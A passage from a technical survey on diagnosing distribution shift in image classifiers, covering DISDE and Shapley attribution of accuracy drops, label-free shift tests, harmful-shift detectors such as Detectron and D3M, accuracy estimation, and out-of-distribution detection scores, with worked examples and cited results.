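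| What Z distinguishes | Harder mix | Changed relation | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither light nor noise | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Day, dusk and night | 1.5 | 3.5 | 16.9 |
| Light and noise | −2 | 0 | 24 |

In the first row, the two sets look identical, so the split attributes the whole rise to a changed relation. In the last row, the noisy dusk images no longer match the training set's dusk images, so the two sets share only day images. The harder-mix term is negative because day images are easier than the training average. If Z also differed between the cameras in day images, the sets would share nothing and the split would be undefined.

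An embedding can hide a pure covariate shift. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) constructs a case in which one feature predicts the label and is high more often in the target set, but the embedding keeps only an unrelated feature. The embedded sets have identical distributions, so every weight is 1. An engineer can estimate these weights perfectly, but the error from the poor embedding remains. A DISDE split on this embedding would attribute any change in the model's error to a changed relation between inputs and labels, although P(Y|X) is the same in both sets.

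This matters for interpreting Cai and colleagues' experiment on satellite images, in which networks classified the use of land or buildings in the FMoW dataset. The training images were taken before 2013 and the target images in 2016 or later, and the two sets had different proportions of images from each world region. Cai and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained by DANN, a domain-adaptation method that uses unlabelled target images to learn an embedding in which training and target images are hard to tell apart. For each network, Z was its own embedding just before the final layer.

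| Part of the drop in accuracy, in points | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Harder mix | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed relation | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| New cases | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

As intended, DANN reduced the two parts that come from differences between the embedded sets, from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the part that comes from the changed relation grew by over 5 points, far more than its standard error of 0.4, and DANN was no more accurate on the target images. Cai and colleagues conclude that forcing the two distributions to match may be inappropriate. For instance, if one region has more farms and another more stadiums, matching the overall distributions could push some stadiums towards farms.

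Some of the movement between rows comes from measuring each network in its own embedding. DANN removes the information that would let a difference appear as new cases, so any remaining errors are likely to count as a changed relation. The experiment is good evidence that the relation between DANN's embedding and the label did not hold reliably from old images to new ones, but it doesn't show that DANN turned one kind of failure into another. Splitting both networks' errors using one common embedding would test that more directly.

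An engineer could reasonably run DISDE with two or three descriptions of the images and trust mainly the conclusions that hold for all of them. Recorded time of day is a good choice for questions about night. The failing network's own embedding is riskier, since it may barely represent lighting. Looking at the most heavily weighted images from each set is also an easy way to check whether they are alike.

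### Sharing out the drop with Shapley values

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, start from a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable, which is the variable's distribution given its direct causes. These factors are the players in a cooperative game. A coalition is a set of factors changed to their target distributions while the rest keep their training distributions. Its value v is the resulting change in the model's performance.

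How much a player adds may depend on which others have already switched, so the Shapley value averages over every order. With n players, player d receives

Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {d}) − v(C)]

where the sum covers all coalitions C that do not contain d.

Without the night images, the target set in the example is half day and half dusk, and its error is 15%, 8 points above training. The players are P(X), here the mix of day and dusk, and P(Y|X). Switching only P(X) raises the error to 10%, so its value is 3 points. Switching only P(Y|X) raises it to 9%, a value of 2. Switching both adds 8 points, more than 3 + 2, because dusk images become both more common and harder. P(X) adds 3 points if it switches first and 6 if it switches second, so its share is the average, 4.5. P(Y|X) adds 2 or 5, so its share is 3.5. DISDE gives similar figures for the same images, with 4.8 points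 for the two mix parts together and 3.2 for the changed relation.

No images exist for most coalitions, so Zhang, Singh and colleagues estimate the coalitions' values by reweighting training images, again with domain classifiers. This works only if every image in the target set could also occur in the training distribution, and unseen night images could not. With exact weights for the original target mix, the reweighted training images would give an error of 6%, below the starting 7%, because they include no night images. DISDE handles this case better because it measures the part of the drop due to such images separately.

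| | DISDE | Shapley attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Three | One for each factor in the graph |
| Causal graph | Not needed | Must be known, with every variable observed |
| Overlap | Some images common to both sets | All target images possible in training |
| Order of changes | Fixed path through the shared distribution | Average over all orders |
| Labelled target images | Needed | Needed |

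The explanation for the same drop in the same data can depend on the causal graph. In the earlier pneumonia example, where the disease becomes more common but looks the same on an X-ray, a graph with an arrow from disease to image attributes the whole drop to P(Y). Reversing the arrow divides the drop between P(X) and P(Y|X), since both have changed. Zhang, Singh and colleagues note that data alone generally cannot determine the arrow's direction. DISDE users face a milder version of this choice, as they can set Z to the label if they suspect label shift.

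The method worked well in tests on images with known shifts when the graph was right. In ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, the label matched the colour in 85% of the training images but matched the digit's shape in only 75%. When the researchers changed the link between colour and label, the method attributed an ordinary network's entire loss of accuracy to that link. It attributed almost nothing to the link for a network trained to ignore colour. The attributions stopped being meaningful when the researchers used a naive set of players, one for each variable's own distribution.

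They also generated artificial faces from a graph of nine attributes, altered between one and six of the factors, and checked whether the factors with the largest attributions were the altered ones. On average, 72% to 100% were correct. Some misses are harmless, because altering a factor may not affect the model. However, the researchers left out the factor for the image given its attributes because it was high-dimensional and did not change in this experiment, although nightfall or a new camera would alter it.

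For photographs, the usable causal graph is often a single arrow between image and label. Camelyon17 is a dataset of tissue slides from five hospitals. Pathologists had labelled the images, so Zhang, Singh and colleagues drew the arrow from image to label. They described each image by its embedding from a network trained on ImageNet. Their method attributed most of the drop in accuracy between hospitals to a change in P(X), the distribution of images. This agrees with other studies in which adapting to unlabelled slides helped, but nobody knows the true split, and the estimated split depends on the embedding here too. A richer graph for street scenes would include the scene itself, which nobody observes directly.

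### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Shapley method to segmentation. The study used brain scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis from four centres, with lesions outlined by seven annotators. The players were acquisition (how the scan is produced) and annotation. The score was the Dice coefficient, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), which is closely related to IoU.

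| What differed | Points attributed to annotation | Points attributed to acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| Imaging centre | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

The method assigns the larger average to the correct source both times, but every spread exceeds its average, so a single hospital could easily get a misleading answer. The method also attributed some of the drop to acquisition when only the annotator was supposed to differ. The team thinks this may be because the annotators labelled different cases, and still wants controlled tests with a known answer. The method's overlap requirement would also be harder to meet at a centre whose scans look unlike any in training, as it is with unseen night images.

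An average drop can also hide a severe one in a small group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model whose accuracy is 85% in one hospital and 83% in another, while some patients fare much worse. Their method, SHIFT, first tests whether covariate shift or a changed relation between inputs and labels has raised the error by more than a chosen tolerance in any sufficiently large subgroup. If so, it tests whether a shift in a few variables would explain the rise. It flags a variable when the test fails to rule out that explanation, so it may flag many variables when the sample is small. SHIFT doesn't need a detailed causal graph. For images, the variables would have to be metadata or named concepts, because a shift in a single embedding coordinate would be hard to interpret.

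*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) examines only changes in the relation between features and labels. Its method, SGShift, searches for the smallest set of features such that updating their effect on the prediction would recover the lost performance. Researchers have applied DISDE mainly outside vision, for instance to test a model for tabular data in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) and to simulated consumers in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026).

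Chen and Xia offer a way to measure concept shift when the two sets barely overlap. They match the training and target distributions by optimal transport, which pairs examples so that the total distance between partners is small, with a slight penalty that makes the best matching unique. The average distance measures covariate shift, S_cov, and the average difference between partners' labels measures concept shift, S_cpt. The target error then satisfies

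target error ≤ training error + a·S_cov + b·S_cpt

where a and b depend on how sharply the model's output and the loss can change. This avoids the undefined night error, because each night image has a partner. But the nearest partner may be a dusk image of a different object, and the difference in labels would then count as concept shift even though the correct label for a night image never changed.

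Chen and Xia tested the bound on embeddings of ColoredMNIST and of PACS, a set of about 10,000 pictures in different visual styles. The bound followed the target error closely on ColoredMNIST. It was looser on PACS but still rose and fell with the error. Training methods that make the embeddings of different sets more alike lowered both the bound and the error on ColoredMNIST, unlike DANN on the satellite images. Because the formula gives an upper limit, its terms can indicate a possible loss but can't be used to work out how many of the 22 points lost in the street example were due to night.

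## Testing whether a set of images has shifted

A team needs labelled target images to divide a drop in accuracy among its sources, and it may have none just after putting a model into use. It can still test whether its target images as a whole differ from a reference set, such as the images it validated the model on. These tests return a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. A small p-value is evidence that P(X) has changed, but it does not mean that the model is doing worse. It is also not evidence that any particular image is unusual, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that single outliers can turn up without any drift.

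### Three tests that need no labels

Comparing sets of images pixel by pixel works poorly because images have so many pixels. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) therefore reduces each image to a short list of numbers and applies standard statistical tests to those lists.

The output test, or black box shift detection, uses the softmax values of the model under examination. For each class, it collects the model's probability for that class on all the reference images and all the target images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

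Z = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_target(z)|

where F(z) is the share of images on which the probability is at most z. Suppose the model gives "bus" a probability of at most 0.3 on 60% of 500 reference images and 50% of 500 target images, and the gap is widest there. Z is then 0.10. With sets of this size, a gap above about 0.086 would arise by luck less than 5% of the time. But a model with ten classes needs ten tests, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the permitted p-value for each from 0.05 to 0.005. The gap would then have to exceed about 0.11, and 0.10 is not enough.

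The embedding test uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It measures the similarity of two embeddings a and b by κ(a,b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The scale σ is usually the median distance between images. The statistic is

MMD² = (average κ within the reference set) + (average κ within the target set) − 2 × (average κ between the sets)

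If the average similarity between images is 0.62 within one set, 0.58 within the other and 0.55 across the two, MMD² is 0.62 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. It would be near zero if images were as similar across the sets as within them. A permutation test checks whether 0.10 is large by repeatedly pooling the images, splitting them at random into two sets of the original sizes and recalculating MMD². The p-value is the share of random splits that produce a value of at least 0.10.

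A domain classifier, which DISDE uses to weight images, can also test whether a set of images has shifted. The engineer trains it on half of the reference images and half of the target images, then checks it on the rest. If 100 images from each set are held out and the classifier assigns 118 of the 200 to the correct set, guessing would produce a result at least that far from 100 about 1% of the time.

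| Test | What it compares | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The model's softmax values, class by class | Changes to which the model's outputs barely respond |
| Embedding | Embeddings from any image network | Changes that the network does not represent, and modest changes in class frequencies |
| Domain classifier | Its own accuracy with that of guessing | Most shifts, when there are few images to train on |

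No test in the table can detect a pure concept shift, which leaves the images unchanged.

Rabanser and colleagues measured how often each test detected ten kinds of artificial shift in small pictures of digits and objects. The shifts included noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class. For the embedding test, the table gives results for the embedding type that worked best.

| Target images | Output test | Embedding test | Domain classifier |
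|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |

Shifts that affected only some of the images were harder to detect. With 100 target images, the output test detected 64% of the shifts that altered every image but only 25% of those that altered a tenth of the images. The test could easily miss a few night scenes in a target set of mostly daytime images.

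### Telling label shift from covariate shift

A team that detects a shift still has to choose a remedy. If only the class frequencies have changed, it can rescale the model's outputs, but the same correction can make matters worse if the cause is a new scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, last revised in June 2025, propose a way to tell these cases apart without target labels:

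1. Run the output test and the embedding test. With C classes, this gives C + 1 p-values, to which the method applies the Bonferroni correction. If none is significant, stop.
2. Estimate how common each class is in the target set.
3. Resample the reference set so that its classes have those frequencies.
4. Repeat the embedding test with the resampled reference set. If the difference has disappeared, conclude that there is label shift only.
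5. If the difference remains, there is covariate shift, so repeat the output test too. If the outputs differed before the resampling and no longer do, conclude that both shifts are present. Otherwise, conclude that there is covariate shift alone.

The second step looks for ratios w_i of each class's target frequency to its reference frequency such that, for every class i,

P_ref(i) ≈ average over target images of p(i|x) / Σ_j w_j p(j|x)

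where p(i|x) is the model's calibrated probability for class i. Dividing by the sum gives less weight to images that probably belong to classes that have become more common, which restores the reference mix. For example, if pneumonia makes up 10% of the reference set and its ratio comes out as 3, the estimated target frequency is 30%, and the third step draws a reference set in which 30% of the patients have pneumonia.

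This estimate is valid only if each class looks the same as before, meaning that P(X|Y) has not changed. If a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy, the model will predict pneumonia more often and the estimated frequency will rise. The resampled reference set may then match the target outputs, and the method will report both shifts although no more patients are ill. A scanner can also change the outputs in a way that no mix of classes reproduces. The difference in outputs then persists after resampling, and the method reports covariate shift alone, even if pneumonia has become more common.

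### Results on X-rays, mammograms and retinal images

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on two collections of chest X-rays, one of mammograms and a set of retinal images combined from three sources. They created shifts by resampling real images to change the share from sick patients, women, each scanner or each source. They ran the method 200 times for every setting, drawing new samples each time. The reference sets had 1,000 or 2,000 images, except for mammography, where they had 1,000 exams of four images each. They always sampled and shuffled whole exams, because treating four images of one patient as independent would produce too many false alarms. Frames from a single drive would need to be kept together for the same reason.

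The output and embedding tests had nearly opposite weaknesses. On mammograms with 250 target exams, the output test detected only 25% of scanner shifts, while the embedding tests detected at least 80%, apart from one that used a network with random weights. On chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women. But it was much better at detecting changes in how common a disease was, while the embedding tests detected fewer than half of those on average. With 1,000 target images, running both together detected over 80% of nearly every kind of shift. False alarms stayed around the intended 5%, except on mammograms, where the output test raised slightly more.

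The embedding test also depended heavily on the network that supplied the embeddings. When the share of women in one X-ray collection fell from 44% to 25%, the test missed the change if it used networks trained on labels, even with large target sets. With self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, it detected 85% of such changes from 250 images and all of them from 1,000. A self-supervised network trained only on everyday photographs from ImageNet worked about as well as those trained on medical images, and sometimes better.

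The full method then had to name the type of shift:

| Actual shift | Target images | Correctly identified, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 500 | 85% |
| Label shift | 1,000 | 95% |
| Covariate shift from scanners or image sources | 500 (250 exams for mammograms) | 89% |
| Both | 1,000 | 85% |

The average for mixed shifts combines results ranging from 75% on one X-ray collection, when the share of women also changed, to 100% on the retinal images.

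The method cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, since both count as covariate shift. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding patient and scanner records to separate the two. Those records could show which one occurred if they cover whatever changed, but a hospital may not have recorded it.

### Shifts that do no harm

A test can correctly detect a shift that does not affect the model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one half of a turntable's rotation and tested it on the other half. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that researchers had assumed to be split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but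 this did not reduce accuracy either.

With large enough sets, a test can detect very small differences, so a tiny p-value doesn't measure how much accuracy has fallen. To check for harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target set and measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this meant labelling 0.1% to 1% of the images. Because these are the least familiar images, the check can overstate the harm across the whole target set.

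### Disagreement as a sign of harm

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, which tests for harmful shift without target labels. If the training data determine how to classify the target images, networks that have learned those data well should give similar answers on the target images. Detectron therefore trains new classifiers to fit the training labels while disagreeing with the deployed model on the target images. The more easily they disagree, the less reason there is to trust the deployed model on those images.

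On a target image that the deployed model assigns to class f, the loss for a new classifier with N classes and probabilities ŷ is

−(1/(N − 1)) Σ_{c≠f} log ŷ_c

This loss is smallest when the classifier divides its probability equally among the classes other than f. With m target images, each has a weight of 1/(m + 1). If there are 50, disagreeing on all of them counts for 50/51, slightly less than classifying one more training image correctly, so fitting the training data takes priority.

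Detectron trains up to five classifiers in turn, each on the target images where the earlier ones still agree with the deployed model. It measures the share of images on which at least one classifier disagrees with the deployed model. To learn how much disagreement is normal, it repeats the procedure on 100 random samples from the original distribution. It raises an alarm if the target images produce more disagreement than 95% of those samples.

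The test works with very few images. The table compares it with the output test on tissue slides from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 on which classifiers do worse.

| Target images | Camelyon17: Detectron | Camelyon17: output test | CIFAR-10.1: Detectron | CIFAR-10.1: output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 16% | 37% | 7% |
| 20 | 100% | 38% | 54% | 5% |
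| 50 | 96% | 87% | 83% | 12% |

Detectron assumes covariate shift, so it cannot detect changes in the correct labels. Its performance also depends on how flexible the new classifiers are. Classifiers too rigid to fit the training data in more than one way cannot disagree with the deployed model, even where it is wrong. Ginsberg and colleagues found that classifiers trained for too long disagree with it on nearly everything, including ordinary images.

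Disagreement also doesn't always mean that the model is wrong. Suppose a model trained on daytime images correctly labels a bus at night. A second network may fit every daytime image and still call the bus a truck, and Detectron would count that against the first model. The experiments can't show how often this leads to false alarms, because accuracy fell in every shift that Ginsberg and colleagues tested. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) addresses a different weakness, the loss that trains the classifiers to disagree. It reports that Detectron detected shifts in heart-disease records significantly better with an improved loss at every sample size. Those records are tables, so the size of the gain for images is unknown.

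### Estimating accuracy from confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates how accurate a model still is, something an alarm doesn't show. ATC uses labelled validation images to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of those images above it equals the model's accuracy on them. The share of target images above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy on the target set.

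Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 validation images right, and its confidence is above 0.62 on 800 of the 1,000. If its confidence is above 0.62 on 65% of the target images, the estimated accuracy is 65%. Some answers above the threshold will be wrong and some below it will be right, but these errors cancel if there are equally many of each. ATC assumes that they still cancel on the target images. If the model becomes confidently wrong at night, the wrong answers above the threshold will outnumber the right answers below it, and the estimate will be too high.

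The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The simpler method uses the model's average confidence as the accuracy estimate. Both methods use confidence values corrected by temperature scaling, and ATC measures confidence by entropy.

| Target images | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 2.7 | 12.8 |
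| Living17, familiar kinds of animal | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Living17, new kinds within the same classes | 11.4 | 26.1 |

The last row is the most relevant to unseen conditions. Its classes were the same as in training but contained kinds of animal the model had never seen, and even the better method was off by over 11 points.

A single threshold can also mislead when some classes are rare, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that addresses this by adjusting confidence separately for each predicted class. It also averages several measures of confidence. Its average error in estimating classification accuracy was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. The improvement was larger for segmentation,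 where background pixels far outnumber all others. In three-dimensional medical scans, the error in the estimated Dice score fell from 16.1 points to 7.7.

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for new scanners and imaging protocols. They advise users to check that the labelling rules and patient population have not changed, and to label a small sample if the shift may be severe. A hospital would need patient records to confirm that the population is the same.

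### Why unlabelled images do not determine accuracy

Suppose a classifier diagnoses pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a certain shadow. In a reference set of 1,000 patients, 100 are sick, and the classifier is right about 900. In a new set of 1,000 unlabelled X-rays, 500 show the shadow. The table shows two ways this could have come about:

| | Shadow: sick / healthy | No shadow: sick / healthy | Accuracy |
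|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 90 / 90 | 10 / 810 | 90% |
| Target set after an outbreak (label shift) | 450 / 50 | 50 / 450 | 90% |
| Target set after another clinic starts forwarding X-rays with the shadow (covariate shift) | 250 / 250 | 6 / 494 | 74% |

In the outbreak, 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones have the shadow, as before. In the other case, half of the patients with the shadow are sick, as before. The images and the model's outputs are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both and be wrong in at least one. The identification method would also fail on this example, reporting label shift in both cases, because it would estimate that half the patients are sick and draw a reference set in which 500 X-rays show the shadow. Real X-rays contain much more detail than one shadow, and the method relies on that detail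 to separate the two cases.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without restrictions on the classifier, no method can determine its accuracy on the target set unless the assumptions about the shift and the available data together leave only one possible P(Y|X) for that set. Assuming covariate shift is enough if every target image could also have occurred in the reference distribution. Assuming label shift can also be enough, but it is impossible to tell from the data alone which assumption to make.

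*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) makes a less restrictive assumption. It allows the labels and a few features to shift together, as long as the distribution of the remaining features stays the same for any given combination of labels and shifted features. If that distribution differs enough between combinations, unlabelled data are sufficient to identify the shift. On datasets with natural shifts, the method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66%. For photographs, the features would probably have to be properties such as time of day or camera type rather than individual pixels, because nightfall changes nearly every pixel.

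### Monitoring a model over time

A team that monitors a model has to test repeatedly, so false alarms accumulate. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period. The method trains a second model to predict the first one's errors, then uses labelled data to choose a threshold on those predictions that separates large errors from small ones. An alarm goes off when the share of new cases above the threshold is clearly higher than the normal rate of large errors, based on confidence bounds that remain valid however often the team tests.

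The second model, which predicts errors, doesn't have to be very accurate. In tests on tabular data such as house prices, the error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. But after the data shifted, usually no more than a quarter of the cases they flagged were false, though in some tests 40% were. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that cases with small errors don't get flagged more often after the shift than before it. This assumption could fail if a vision model works well at night but the error predictor treats every dark image as a likely mistake.

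*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) adapts the disagreement test for places that can't keep the training data, such as a hospital with privacy rules. Its method, D3M, trains a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each image instead of a single set. Before deployment, D3M takes samples of held-out images. For each sample, it draws many alternative sets of answers from that range and records the highest rate of disagreement with the network's average answer. After deployment, it does the same for incoming images and raises an alarm if their disagreement is unusually high. Unlike Detectron, it trains no new classifiers after deployment.

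On Camelyon17, D3M detected the shift 89% of the time with 10 images and 99% with 50. Nguyen and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to the best alternatives, but they allowed it a false-alarm rate of 10%. Their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a rate of 5%, so the comparison probably favours D3M. D3M's results also varied more from run to run than those of the other methods. More encouragingly, it raised few alarms on hospital records from successive half-years in which the model's performance hardly changed. Benchmarks containing only harmful shifts cannot test whether a method avoids such alarms.

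Other recent work tries to rely less on any one signal or assumption. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines confidence with how widely a model's predictions are spread over the classes, since confidence is often poorly calibrated under shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods for estimating performance assume that P(Y|X) stays the same, and addresses cases where the population changes and data quality deteriorates at the same time, as might happen if a clinic took on older patients just as its scanner developed a fault.

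Dombrowski and colleagues recommend re-evaluating the model on current data after an alarm, before deciding whether to retrain it. This doesn't require many labels. If a team labels 200 randomly chosen target images and the model gets 80% right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the target data is about 74% to 86%, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

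## Establishing that an object or condition was absent from training

A test on a whole target set can reveal a shift without showing that the object or condition in a particular failing image was absent from training. To check whether it was absent, an engineer can look for signs of novelty in the model's response to the image or search the training data for the object or condition. The first method is more convenient because it needs little more than the model and the image, but its results are harder to interpret.

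### Scoring a single image

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection gives each image a score and treats the image as unfamiliar if the score falls below a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the usual measure of confidence:

MSP(x) = max_k p_k

The energy score instead uses the class scores z_k from before the softmax:

energy score(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose a classifier for buses, trucks and cars gives a photograph of a bus the scores 12, 9 and 8, and a photograph of a camel 4, 1 and 0. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the MSP is 0.94 for both. The energy score is 12.1 for the bus and 4.1 for the camel, so a threshold between them would flag the camel. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) traces this score to a theoretical relationship between an image's energy and its likelihood under the training distribution.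 But ordinary training doesn't guarantee that relationship, because adding the same number to all of an image's class scores doesn't change its softmax values or training loss.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the embedding e(x). If μ_c is the average embedding of the training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance of the embeddings around those averages, the score is

M(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

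Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary little. If embeddings have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, an image 2 units from the nearest class average scores −1 if it deviates in the first direction and −16 if it deviates in the second.

Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of familiar images that a detector accepts against the share of unfamiliar images that it wrongly accepts, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Another common measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar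 images.

Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar images are. If 100 of 100,000 street images show something new and FPR@95 is 20%, the detector catches 80 of them but also raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) question whether the usual metrics fit practical needs and object to treating OOD detection only as a binary classification task.

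### Uncertain labels and atypical features

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no improvement to scores such as maximum softmax probability (MSP) and Mahalanobis distance will make them reliable signs of novelty. MSP measures how confident a classifier is about which of its own labels fits, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the image's embedding is. Neither measures the probability that the image came from another distribution. Training only on familiar classes also doesn't push a classifier to learn the features that would reveal a new one.

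A ResNet-18 network trained on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks classified those three classes with 95% accuracy. When the network was then tested on dogs, the Mahalanobis score separated them from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The embeddings of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, apparently because the features the network had learned for telling cats from vehicles also fitted dogs.

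To find out how common such overlap is, Li, Lu and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet on three sets of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-OOD (photographs of other classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). For each network and image set, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the network's embeddings. A real detector could not be trained this way, because it has no examples of the unfamiliar images. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups.

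Like the oracle, a Mahalanobis score computed on only a few principal components of the embeddings beat the original score. Its AUROC was more than 10 percentage points higher on average when the components were chosen by their results on the unfamiliar images. But for one of the networks, the components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist, so an engineer would have to know what kind of novelty to expect before choosing them.

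The paper slightly overstates its case in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible, since a nonlinear classifier might separate some images that a linear one cannot. Some of the missing information may also survive elsewhere in the network, since *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) found that the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images grew at the final layer. The gap between the oracle and practical detectors is harder to dismiss, and Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap for detectors based on a network's response to small perturbations. Across 19 settings with documents, text and photographs, a classifier given the correct labels separated new classes with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels closed the gap.

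A classifier's confidence is weak evidence of whether an object was in its training data. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier has low confidence in any one label even though the image is familiar. When Li, Lu and colleagues used confidence to distinguish these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A low score on a street image that the model gets wrong could therefore come from an object absent from training, such as a camel, but also from a bus next to a truck or a smear that nobody could identify. Conversely, networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet images. Across 14 networks, scores based on the model's outputs had an average FPR@95 above 60%.

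Two common remedies require examples of unfamiliar images during training:

- **Outlier exposure** trains the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outliers. It improved the detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes in changed conditions. That would be a poor trade for a car that has to recognise pedestrians at night.
- **An extra "unknown" class** works if the outliers in training resemble those met later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its unknowns, recognised bottles and cans as unknown but did badly on hamsters and mice.

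Another approach is to model the density p(x) of the training images and reject images that are unlikely under it. Zhang and Wischik note in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that this has failed with deep networks. They argue for a likelihood ratio instead, which compares an image's probability under the training distribution with its probability under a stand-in for the unfamiliar distribution. An engineer diagnosing past failures can estimate such a ratio by training a domain classifier on the target images, which a detector in a moving car doesn't have in advance. The ratio could still reflect a new camera as easily as a new object.

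### What OOD detectors achieve

Defenders of OOD detection can point out that the scores often work well despite their flawed rationale. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier. The table gives the best result on each of five test sets.

| Unfamiliar images | Number of images | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.998 |
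| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 0.842 |

A user who has to choose a detector in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Many of the "unfamiliar" classes in the table were also probably in EVA02-L's training data, even though they were not among the classes it could give as answers. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection on which EVA02-L had trained before its final training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

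Fi-ImageNet-1k comes from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled the 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed that 655 of these show something identifiable outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish originally labelled "electric ray". These images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector can't use differences in source or style to tell them apart. More than half show a close relative of the class in the original label, and *BootOOD* (2025) notes that detectors' performance often plateaus when new classes resemble known ones. ImageNet's training set probably contains similar mistakes, so some Denison barbs may have been in training under the wrong label.

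Vision-language models allow a different approach, because they can compare an image with the names of things outside the familiar classes. In a method called NegLabel, the score is the share of an image's total similarity that falls on familiar names:

s(x) = Σ_familiar exp(cos/0.01) / (Σ_familiar exp(cos/0.01) + Σ_other exp(cos/0.01))

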